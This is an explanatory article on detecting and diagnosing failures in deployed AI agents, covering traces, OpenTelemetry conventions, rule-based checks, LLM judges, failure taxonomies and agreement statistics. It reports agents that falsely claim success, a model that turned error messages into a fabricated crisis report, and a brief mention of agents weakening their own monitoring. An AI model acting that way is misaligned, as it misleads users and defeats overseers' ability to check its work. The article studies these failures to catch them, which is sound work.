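# Detecting and diagnosing failures in deployed AI agents: traces, failure taxonomies and automated evaluators

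## Agent runs, traces, evaluators and measures of agreement

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. It takes a request, chooses an action such as a database search or a refund, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, query business data, prepare insurance approvals and repair software. Failure detection means finding out which attempts at these tasks went wrong, and diagnosis means finding out what went wrong and at which step.

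Programmers have long detected and diagnosed failures in ordinary software with the help of error signals that agents mostly lack. As Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail without any signal and go on to a wrong or unsafe result. The consequences of a bad early decision may appear only many steps later.

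### One run of a shop agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle its customer messages. A customer has two open orders, number 4417 for a desk lamp and number 4471 for a kettle, and asks the agent to cancel the lamp.

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the customer's list of orders | Two open orders, 4417 and 4471 |
| 2 | Looks up order 4471 | A kettle, still in the warehouse |
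| 3 | Looks up the shop's cancellation rules | Customers may cancel until the parcel leaves |
| 4 | Cancels order 4471 | "Success" |
| 5 | Tells the customer: "I've cancelled your lamp order." | Nothing; the agent stops |

A run is the whole attempt, from request to end. Research papers also call it an episode, a trajectory or a trial. Each row is a step, meaning one action or message. Five steps is realistic for a simple service. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a survey of people who build agents, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 68% of deployed systems take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Agents that fix software problems often need more than 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues.

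A trace is the stored record of a run, and it consists of spans. Each span covers one unit of work, such as a single call to the model or to a tool, and records its inputs, outputs and timing. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* documents a format that software teams used for websites before agents existed. In this format, every span carries its trace's identifier and its parent span's identifier, so a program can rebuild the order and nesting of the work. Step 2 above would probably leave two spans, one for the model call that produced the number 4471 and one for the tool call that fetched the kettle.

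Step 2 is also where the agent makes its first error. An error is a wrong action at a step, whether or not the run recovers from it. If the agent had compared the kettle with the customer's request at step 3 and gone back to the list, the trace would still contain the error, but the customer would have got what she wanted. A failure concerns the whole run, which either does not achieve what it should or does something it must not. This run fails in both ways, since the lamp is on its way and the kettle is not. Steps 4 and 5 are wrong too, so a team that wants to repair the agent has to look for the decisive error, the one whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success.

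A failure that raises no technical alarm, like this one, is called a silent failure. OpenTelemetry gives each span a status. The default, "Unset", means that the operation finished without an error, while "Error" is for events such as an HTTP 500, the code that a web server returns when it breaks down. Here the cancellation tool received a valid number for an order that the customer was entitled to cancel, and it cancelled that order, so every step finished without an error and in normal time.

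An agent can produce a wrong result without triggering an error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a database query that runs without errors but groups the figures by the wrong key. The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with tools that return a well-formed response with an HTTP success code but a wrong number.

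The cheerful message at step 5 makes the failure harder to find. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the system shows otherwise. After a crash or a refusal, the customer at least knows that the problem is still open. Advani sorted 1,730 failed runs from simulated customer service, mainly by the wording of the agent's last message, and classed 45% of the failures in the airline tasks, 47% in the retail tasks and 3% in the telecom tasks as false successes. A plausible reason for the low telecom share is that the simulated customer there also has tools and can check whether the phone works again, though Advani wants more test settings of this type before calling it the cause.

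### Gold answers, and what stands in for them

Advani could count these failures because the runs came from a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks whose designers know how each task should end. This known correct outcome is the gold answer. Advani used *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model plays the customer while the agent works on a mock database. When the conversation ends, a scoring procedure checks the result. Depending on the task, it compares the database with the expected state, tests a condition such as whether the customer's phone has service, or looks for required actions in the record. Some tasks also require checking that the agent gave the customer certain information, or checking a plain-language statement about the conversation.

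For the shop run, the gold answer would be that order 4417 is cancelled and order 4471 is open. The run fails as soon as its result is compared with this answer, regardless of how step 5 is worded. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same distinction between transcript and outcome. A booking agent may end by saying that the customer has a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

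People write gold answers and sometimes get them wrong. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark's first version, including incorrect answer keys and contradictions in the policy. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected many tasks, according to *𝜏³-Bench*, its announcement of the 2026 version. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution did. Still, a benchmark with some wrong gold answers is far easier to work with than a service that has no gold answers.

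A live service usually has no gold answers, because nobody wrote down beforehand how each customer's request should end. The right ending depends on what the customer wanted, and the only evidence of that is her message. To supply a gold answer for each request, someone would have to work through it properly, which amounts to doing the agent's job a second time. Old answers seldom help either, because the same query can have several acceptable responses, and which ones are acceptable may depend on who is asking, as Huo and colleagues point out.

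The difficulty of detecting an agent's mistakes varies by field. Compilers and tests can check much of a coding agent's work within minutes. By contrast, Pan and colleagues describe an AI agent used in insurance whose developers learn of its mistakes through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests with real users.

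Without gold answers, a team can have people read the runs, write fixed rules, or ask another language model for a verdict. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of 31 deployed systems used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules (respondents could give more than one answer). The sample is small and skewed toward the researchers' own professional networks, and the answers date from 2025, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

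Human review is the standard for judging other evaluators. A person who reads the shop agent's trace carefully will notice the mismatch at step 2, where the customer wants a lamp and the record shows a kettle. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on eight weeks of incident reports from one live agent system, where the best detector of silent failures was a human reading the output. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of written checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident in advance, but they stopped 87% from happening again. Human review is slow and expensive, and a busy service produces more traces than its staff can read.

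An evaluator is any automatic procedure that gives a verdict on a run or part of one. The simplest are fixed rules in ordinary code. Anthropic describes these as fast, cheap and reproducible, but says they reject valid runs that depart from the expected pattern. They also can't detect failures in anything they don't compare. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tried a rule that checks only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change took place. In one of Im's runs, an airline agent cancels a reservation although the airline's policy forbids it. The conversation ends smoothly and an LLM judge passes the run, but the rule flags it because the agent should have refused and left the database unchanged.

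The same rule would not flag the shop run, because the request called for a cancellation and one happened. The rule also still depends partly on gold answers, since someone has to state whether each type of request should lead to a change.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives all or part of a trace and returns a verdict, often with a reason. Its prompt usually contains a rubric, the written criteria that a judge or a human rater applies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and was the first systematic study of it. The paper found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, but it did not test the method on agent runs.

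A judge can assess free text that no rule anticipates, and it could in principle catch the mix-up of lamp and kettle. But if it gets only the customer's message and the agent's reply, it will miss the error because neither mentions the kettle. Anthropic adds that judges cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same input, and need calibration against human graders. There is little evidence from real services. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only nine sources that had evaluated their methods in live production, and describes the agreement of LLM evaluators with users and experts as weakly tested.

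### Recall, precision and kappa

To find out how far it can trust a judge, a team compares the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same runs. For example, out of 100 runs of the shop agent, people might mark 20 as failures and the judge might mark 15, with 12 runs marked by both.

| | Judge fails the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans fail the run | 12 | 8 | 20 |
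| Humans pass the run | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

For now, we assume the human labels are correct. Recall is the share of real failures that the evaluator flags, 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures, 12 of 15, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that the evaluator flags, 3 of 80, or 3.75%. A team that opened only the flagged runs would waste time on three sound runs and miss the eight failures that the evaluator passed, unless a customer complained.

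The judge and the humans give the same verdict on 12 + 77 = 89 runs, so their raw agreement is 89%. That sounds better than it is, because most runs are sound and a judge that passed all 100 would still reach 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if both sides kept their overall rates but assigned verdicts at random. Both would then fail the same run with probability 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, and both would pass it with probability 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.71, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.18 / 0.29, or about 0.62.

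*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains the fraction as the raters' agreement beyond chance, divided by the agreement beyond chance that two perfectly agreeing raters would reach. In the example, that is 18 percentage points out of a possible 29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

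The result depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also describes a version that assumes each rater tosses a fair coin, which makes chance agreement 50% and gives 0.78 for the same table. Cohen's version uses each rater's own rates, but it can still mislead when failures are rare. Kappa also treats the two raters alike, so it would be the same if the judge had marked 20 runs as failures and the humans 15. Only recall and precision show whether the judge misses failures or flags runs that the humans passed.

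Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works for several and allows for runs that a rater skipped. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance.

In practice, a team first records its agent's runs and catches the failures that ordinary checks can detect. It then sorts the remaining failures into types, builds evaluators for them and tests those evaluators against human raters. The team can then run the evaluators on live traffic, but it still has to find the step that caused the failure in each flagged run.

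## Recording agent runs and catching failures with ordinary checks

A run leaves a trace only if some code records one. This code, called instrumentation, wraps the agent's calls to models and tools, opening a span when a call starts and closing it when the call returns. It then sends the spans to an observability tool, which stores them and uses their trace and parent identifiers to draw them as a tree.

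OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how to record a run of Copilot, the coding assistant in the VS Code editor. The developer turns on trace export in the settings, starts a free viewer on the same computer, asks Copilot a question and opens the trace. The span at the top of the tree, `invoke_agent`, covers the whole run. Below it, each model call has a `chat` span and each tool call has an `execute_tool` span.

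The run in which the shop agent cancelled a kettle instead of a lamp would leave ten spans:

```
Span                            Recorded only on request
invoke_agent shop_agent
├─ chat                         customer's message; choice of list_orders
├─ execute_tool list_orders     result: orders 4417 and 4471
├─ chat                         choice of get_order with 4471
├─ execute_tool get_order       argument: 4471; result: kettle, in warehouse
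├─ chat                         choice of get_rules
├─ execute_tool get_rules       result: the cancellation rules
├─ chat                         choice of cancel_order with 4471
├─ execute_tool cancel_order    argument: 4471; result: "Success"
└─ chat                         "I've cancelled your lamp order."
```

Steps 1 to 4 each produce a model call and a tool call, and step 5 produces only a model call. By default, the instrumentation leaves out everything in the right-hand column. It records only the names of the model and the tools, the durations, the reason the model stopped each time, and the number of tokens (the word fragments providers charge for). From these, a reader or an evaluator could tell that the agent looked up an order, read the rules and cancelled something, but not that it cancelled the wrong order.

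Good instrumentation also takes work. Agents often call tools that run in a company's own code, and a general-purpose instrumentation library may not record those calls, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to add spans for them by hand. For each new agent framework, someone has to find where instrumentation can attach, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes "substantial engineering time" and describes a trial in which agents write the instrumentation and engineers review it.

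### The OpenTelemetry conventions and their gaps

Tools from different companies can read the same trace only if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names, called "semantic conventions", including a set for generative AI. Under these conventions, a span for a model call must include the operation and the provider, and should include the model that answered, the token counts and the reason for stopping. If the call fails, the span includes an error type such as `timeout` or `500`. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the whole run, with the agent's name and version and an identifier for the conversation. A team can use that identifier to connect the shop run to a later one in which the same customer asks why her lamp has arrived.

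Recording prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results is optional because they are often large and may contain personal data. OpenTelemetry considers it reasonable to put them directly on the spans in a test environment. For live services with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends keeping them in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span. Setting up a separate store takes more work than changing a setting, but a team that keeps the default, which omits this content, will have very little information for diagnosing failures.

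The conventions' official status is "Development", so names can still change. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository so that the group in charge could publish changes without waiting for the main release cycle, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). As of 21 August, the new repository had no official release (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026).

Some field names have already changed. For example, one release replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` (Greptime, 2026). A dashboard that filters on the old name will show nothing from services that use the new one. A company can easily have both names in use, because OpenTelemetry tells existing instrumentation to keep the old conventions unless the developer opts in to the new ones.

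There are also rival conventions. A talk abstract for Open Source Summit Europe (2026) describes several projects solving the same problems under incompatible names. One rival, OpenInference, may stop being a separate standard, since its creator Arize donated it to OpenTelemetry in June 2026, according to a post on Dynatrace Community. For now, a team comparing traces from two frameworks should expect to translate between them.

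Even with every option switched on, a trace can lack the information needed to diagnose a failure. The conventions define tool span fields for the arguments and the result, but none for the state of the database before and after a write. The shop's cancellation tool returns only "Success". To record what changed, the shop would have to read both orders before and after the call and store the difference in a custom field. That field would show that order 4471 went from open to cancelled and order 4417 stayed open.

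Hand-offs between agents are another weak point. Sentry's *AI Agent Observability* lists state lost during hand-offs among the possible causes of a wrong answer. In its example, a research agent passes its work to a writing agent through a tool called `transfer_to_writer`, and the writing agent's spans appear beneath that tool's span. The tree shows that a hand-off took place, but not what the research agent passed on unless the team also records the content.

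*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, treats messages and hand-offs between agents as a separate category of log data, because records of each agent's model and tool calls do not cover them. It also treats permissions as a separate category. A log can show which agent issued a refund without showing whether that agent had the authority to do so.

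A record must not depend on the agent it records. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own monitoring, ABC News reported. One remedy is to capture calls outside the agent's runtime, such as at the gateway through which its tool calls pass. Wang and colleagues call this boundary interception. OpenTelemetry (2026) has also released version 1.0 of a tool that captures traces from running Linux programs without changing their source code. It starts with request rates, errors and delays, so it is probably better at confirming that a call took place than at explaining why the agent made it.

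The same principle applies to alarms. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a nine-hour outage of an assistant's message gateway during which three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked the notifications, a monitoring script wrote a warning to a log without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. The owner then made it a rule to send failure alerts through a channel that the failing component cannot take down.

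### Checks that need no model

Once the runs are on record, a team can test them with ordinary code. Such checks are cheap enough to apply to every run.

| Check | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Crashes, refused requests, server errors | Wrong results from calls that succeed |
| Timeouts | Hung tools, very slow model calls | Fast wrong answers |
| Malformed tool arguments | Missing fields, wrong types, tools that do not exist | Valid values that are wrong for this request |
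| Repeated calls | Loops of identical calls | Loops in which the agent varies the arguments |
| Token and cost limits | Runs that go on far too long | Short, cheap failures |
| Missing final output | Runs that end without an answer | Wrong or untrue answers |
| Assertions on database state | Changes that break a rule of the business | Permitted changes that the customer did not want |

The shop run passes all seven, at least in the form in which a team would first write them.

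The check for exceptions is the easiest to set up, but also the easiest to misread. A failed search that the agent repeats successfully is an error but not a failure, and a team that raises an alarm for each one will soon ignore the alarms. It helps to count an error only if the same tool never succeeds later in that run. The check can also miss errors. If the agent's code catches an exception and instead gives the model a sentence such as "order not found", the span may close normally. Monitoring only the outermost request misses even more. In an example from Sentry, the web server returns a success code after 4.2 seconds, although the third of five model calls inside that request chose the wrong tool and got outdated information.

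The whole run and each span within it need their own timeouts. If an agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, the span durations show whether the time went to the model, a slow tool or retries.

A program can check a tool call's arguments against the tool's schema, which formally lists the fields the tool accepts. In an example from OpenTelemetry's documentation, a weather tool requires a location and a unit of temperature, so a call with only a location would fail the check. It is best to run this check just before the tool runs, because the program can then block the call and can read the arguments even if the trace does not store them. The shop could add stricter conditions, such as requiring that the order belong to this customer and still be in the warehouse, both of which are true of order 4471.

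A simple repetition check counts calls within a run that have the same tool name and arguments, and raises an alarm at the third. The count should reset after every write, because an agent is right to read an order again after changing it. Status-query tools need an exemption, because an agent waiting for a slow job has good reason to repeat the query. The check is much cruder if arguments aren't recorded, since five calls to `get_order` may concern five different orders.

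Token limits catch long loops sooner than one might expect, because an agent usually sends the model the whole history again at every call. If the instructions take $b$ tokens and each step adds $d$ tokens to the history, the total input over $n$ calls is

$$nb + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens added per step, five calls use 15,000 input tokens and forty calls use 470,000, so eight times as many calls use about 31 times as many tokens. To calculate the cost, the team has to multiply the token counts by the provider's prices, which may be lower for cached text. OpenTelemetry's input total already includes cached tokens, so adding them again overstates the cost.

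Stopping a run when it reaches its limit saves money, but if the agent has already cancelled an order and not yet refunded it, the customer is left without a refund. For agents that change data, it is often safer to send an alert or transfer the run to a human.

A check for missing output belongs at the point of delivery. In the assistant system from *When Errors Become Narratives*, the agent saved a note about a completed task in a file that the surrounding software treated as a control file. For the next 13 hours, the model answered every message with a short acknowledgement code, which the gateway removed before sending the reply. The user received nothing, even though the model's output was never empty. A run that never starts is harder to catch because it leaves no trace, and a team can detect it only by comparing the traces with a list of expected runs. The stop reason is also worth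 checking, since `length` means that the model reached its token limit and may have stopped mid-answer.

Assertions on database state come closest to checking the outcome. After each run, a program can verify that no refund exceeds the original payment, that no order is both shipped and cancelled, and that if the agent reported a cancellation in its final message, it did cancel an order during that run. The last check would catch many of Advani's false successes. Like Im's rule, it would not catch the shop run, because the agent did cancel an order.

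The shop could add a rule that flags a run when the cancelled product's name doesn't contain the customer's word "lamp". This rule would catch the failed run, but it would also flag a correct run in which the customer had written "the light I ordered". Someone would also have to think of the rule first, which usually happens after an agent has cancelled the wrong product.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant system

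*When Errors Become Narratives* (June 2026), by the independent researcher Wei Wu, gives the most detailed record of what gets past such checks. Wu runs a personal assistant that has been in continuous use since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac, uses models from eight providers, and sends replies and digests through messaging apps. At the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system follows written rules about its setup and behavior.

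Wu collected every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went on for a time while all automatic indicators were green, and ended with a full written analysis. There were 22. The silence lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu sorted them into five classes according to how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | Some shell commands work on the Linux development machine but behave differently on the Mac |
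| False design assumptions | 4 | A program read the model's output by line position, so one omitted line shifted every later field |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A series of error messages became a report on a crisis that never happened |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

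The "502" incident shows the risk of relying on exceptions. The provider's response contained the true cause, but it passed through three layers of software on its way to the owner, and each layer dropped some of the information. An alarm arrived on two consecutive days, but it was useless because it didn't indicate that the daytime jobs had used up the quota.

The failure that went unnoticed longest, for 60 days, was a backup that the Mac's security system was blocking. The security system also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. A check therefore needs to distinguish between an empty result that means there is no problem and one caused by a lack of permission.

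Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous of the five classes and calls it "fail-plausible". An internal error gets into the text that a model receives, and the model turns it into a fluent, believable and false account for the user. The clearest case involved a nightly job that asked a model to extract signals from about 290 notes and then asked a model to combine them. One malformed character in the collected text cut a request short, and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. The job's logging function wrote to the same output that the next stage read as data, so error messages piled up in place of the extracted signals. The second stage, which had instructions to find connections between fields, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

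The finished digest would have passed a check for exceptions, delay or missing text. Checking every span for errors would probably have flagged the rejected request, well before the model wrote about it. The most important repair was a tiny change that sent the log messages to a separate channel from the data.

In a second incident, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to give a background program access to the whole disk.

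The other two incidents fit Wu's description less well. In one, the fault lay with a fallback script rather than a model. After a model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded the call as successful. In the other, the model had a correct list of research papers and concluded from it that the user's project must have been released. Only two incidents, then, show a model turning an error or an alert into a story. They still matter because this can happen whenever a model receives an error message where data should be, and many agents feed tool output straight back to the model.

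Wu estimates that a person found roughly 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but that follows from how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test catches never becomes silent. Wu acknowledges that the 70% may also partly reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, and later added a language model that reviews it daily.

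All of this evidence comes from one system with one human operator, who is also the paper's only author. Wu and Claude, the Anthropic model that helped build the system, classified the incidents without an independent rater, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incidents also exclude any failures that nobody has noticed yet. The study is good evidence that a system can pass thousands of tests and still fail silently for weeks, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other systems.

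Ordinary checks did better against failures that Wu already knew. Repairing a single bug was rarely enough. Two days after one such repair, an automatic editing tool put the same mistake into eight other scripts. Mistakes stopped coming back only when Wu wrote a program that searched the entire codebase for that type of mistake. Wu also tests each new check by breaking the system on purpose and seeing whether the check fails. One check still passed, and the investigation showed that 67 checks had been running an empty command, and passing, for months.

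## Building a taxonomy of failures from real traces

A failure taxonomy is a list of named and defined types of failure. A team with a hundred failed runs needs one to work out which repair would help most and what an evaluator should look for. Developers usually build the list by reading traces, a practice they call error analysis. They borrowed it from grounded theory, a method from the 1960s in which social scientists derive categories from their data instead of choosing them beforehand.

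### From notes to types

Building a taxonomy starts with a sample of runs. *Error Analysis for LLM Applications*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes a tool for storing traces, demonstrates the method on a chatbot that helps a parent with phone problems. It recommends about 100 runs, chosen for variety rather than at random. The sample should include long conversations, slow runs, unusually cheap or expensive runs, runs that someone has already flagged, and some successful runs.

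A sample like this helps a team find types of failure, but it gives biased estimates of how common they are. Only 11 of the chatbot's 478 sessions (about 2%) had more than one turn, yet all 11 went into the sample of 100. A failure that occurs only in multi-turn sessions would look almost five times as common as it is. A team that wants rates for live traffic needs to either draw a random sample as well or weight each group by its share of that traffic.

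Next, someone reads each run and writes a short note in plain words on what went wrong, without choosing from a list. Researchers call this open coding, where a "code" is a label for a passage of text. The note should describe behavior and leave the diagnosis for later. In one of Langfuse's examples, the bot tells a user that it can't look up printer manuals, although its instructions allow web searches. The note should record that, not a guess that the search tool is broken.

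Langfuse advises noting only the first error in a run, because later ones often follow from it. In the run where the shop agent cancelled a kettle instead of a lamp, the reviewer would note that the agent looked up the wrong order at step 2, but would not note the false message at step 5. Researchers differ on which errors to record. *Aegis* (2025), a study of 142 failed runs, labels only the first subtask that fails and ignores slips that the agent corrects, while the annotators for *AgentRx* (2026) also recorded errors the agent recovered from. Either rule is defensible, but a team has to use one consistently because they give different counts for the same runs.

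Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, say a subject expert should write the notes. The expert should annotate at least 30 runs before any model suggests problems. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) explains that a model's guesses can bias the expert, who may then overlook failures that only someone who knows the product would recognize. After those runs, a model can search the rest for similar cases, and the expert accepts or rejects each one.

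Then comes the grouping of notes into types, called axial coding, which Husain and Shankar consider the most important step. Langfuse's rule is to put notes together if they share a root cause and to separate them if they don't, even when they sound alike. Suppose the shop has these five notes:

| | Note | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer wanted the lamp order cancelled. Agent looked up the kettle order and cancelled that. | Wrong item |
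| 2 | Customer wanted a rug order cancelled. Agent cancelled it without opening the rules, which exclude made-to-order goods. | Unchecked rule |
| 3 | Customer wanted a refund for a blue mug. Agent refunded the green mug from the same parcel. | Wrong item |
| 4 | Customer asked how long she had to return a coat. Agent said 60 days without opening the rules. The limit is 30. | Unchecked rule |
| 5 | Customer wanted one parcel sent to her mother. Agent changed the address on a different parcel. | Wrong item |

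Notes 1 and 2 need different repairs, although a language model might well group them because both describe a cancellation that should not have happened. For the lamp, the shop could make the cancellation tool ask for the product's name and compare it with the order. That check would not have prevented the rug's cancellation, because the agent had the right order but failed to read the rules.

The shop then writes a definition, an example and a boundary rule for each type. *Wrong item* means the agent acts on an order or product other than the one the customer meant, as with the lamp. *Unchecked rule* means the agent states or applies a shop rule without opening it during the run, as with the coat. If the agent opened the rule and misread it, the run belongs under another type.

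Many boundary rules come from disagreements. Suppose two colleagues label a sixth run, in which a customer with two lamps on order writes "cancel the lamp" and the agent cancels the older one without asking. One colleague labels this *wrong item*, but the other objects that nobody could have known which lamp she meant. They agree that *wrong item* applies only if the request and the records were enough to identify the item, and they add a third type for failing to ask.

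People can also disagree about causes, or change their minds about them. Langfuse's chatbot spoke to a parent as if it were their child. A model first grouped runs where the bot never said it wasn't the child with runs where it actively played the child. Langfuse separated the two because it judged their causes to be different, but a few steps later attributed both to the same badly tuned instruction. A team should expect to regroup its notes after trying a repair.

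Several people should label the same runs before anyone relies on the definitions. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) report that annotators in their pilot agreed at a kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of unclear boundaries. After the team rewrote the definitions and boundary rules, a second annotator who had not seen the earlier labels agreed with the first at kappas of 0.61 to 0.79, depending on the kind of label and the source of the failures.

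Husain and Shankar prefer to leave the decisions to one expert, a "benevolent dictator". This is faster, and probably the right way for a small team to write the notes. But it doesn't test whether the written definitions mean the same thing to other people, which they must if a judge model is going to apply them.

Reading can stop when new runs no longer add or change types, a point that researchers call saturation. Langfuse's rule of thumb is 20 runs without a new type, and it expects most teams to get there after about 100 runs. Husain and Shankar recommend at least 100. These numbers suit common failures. If a type occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the probability that a random sample of $n$ runs contains no case of it is

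$$(1-p)^n$$

A failure type that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 20 runs, but less than a 1% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. For a type that occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in a sample of 100 is still 37%. A service with 10,000 runs a week would then have about 100 failures a week of a type missing from the taxonomy. Searching for suspicious runs makes rare types easier to find. Complaints and incident reports also help, especially with rare failures that do serious harm.

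Language models can also carry out the whole procedure. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a system in which one model writes notes on each run, with quotations as evidence. A second model groups the notes from a batch of runs, and a third compares the groups with the existing list and adds, merges or splits types. The process stops once two batches in a row add fewer new types than a set threshold.

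AutoTraceGT's failure types covered 74% to 91% of the types experts had already identified on three benchmarks. It did less well on individual runs, covering the experts' explanation of what went wrong in only 58% of runs on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. It also found types that the experts' lists lacked, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

These results show that a model can write a useful first draft of a taxonomy. They are weaker evidence that the draft is complete, because the system is instructed to merge new groups into existing types wherever possible, so additions would slow somewhat even if the draft were incomplete.

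### MAST and its fourteen types

A team can also start from a published taxonomy. The usual reference is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers systems in which several agents work together by exchanging messages. One such system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with separate agents acting as chief executive, programmer and reviewer.

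Six experts read 150 traces of five such systems working on programming and mathematics tasks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines of text, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts labeled what they saw, compared the labels across systems, and continued until they found no new types of failure in further traces.

Three annotators then tested the draft in three rounds. In each round, they independently labeled five traces, discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, added, merged or removed failure types. The discussions took about ten hours in all. Agreement was very high in the final rounds, with an average kappa of 0.88, but the annotators had labeled only 15 traces and had spent those hours settling what the definitions meant. A newcomer working from the written definitions would probably agree with them less often.

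The result was 14 types in three categories:

| Type | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | Breaking a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | Needlessly redoing completed steps | 15.7% |
| Loss of conversation history | Forgetting recent exchanges and going back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
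| Unaware of termination conditions | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.4%** |
| Conversation reset | Restarting the dialogue without reason | 2.2% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Going ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | Drifting away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Information withholding | Not passing on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
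| Ignoring another agent's input | Disregarding what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Doing something other than what the reasoning called for | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | Stopping before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Skipping all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | Checking, but wrongly | 9.1% |

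The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels. Step repetition makes up 15.7% of the labels, but the share of runs in which it occurs may be different.

OpenAI's o1 model produced the labels behind these figures, because 1,642 traces were too many for people to label. Cemri and colleagues gave the model each trace and the definitions. On traces that humans had also labeled, its agreement with them (kappa) was 0.58 with the definitions alone and 0.77 once the prompt included labeled examples. Even with the examples, it missed 23% of the labels that the humans had given. Labeling cost about $1.80 per trace on average.

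The shares also come from runs on older models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, and the choice of model greatly affects how often a failure occurs. In 100 runs of MetaGPT, another simulated software company, the annotator found step repetition 99 times when the agents ran on CodeLlama and 35 times when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5-Coder. The table is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to look for first in a current agent.

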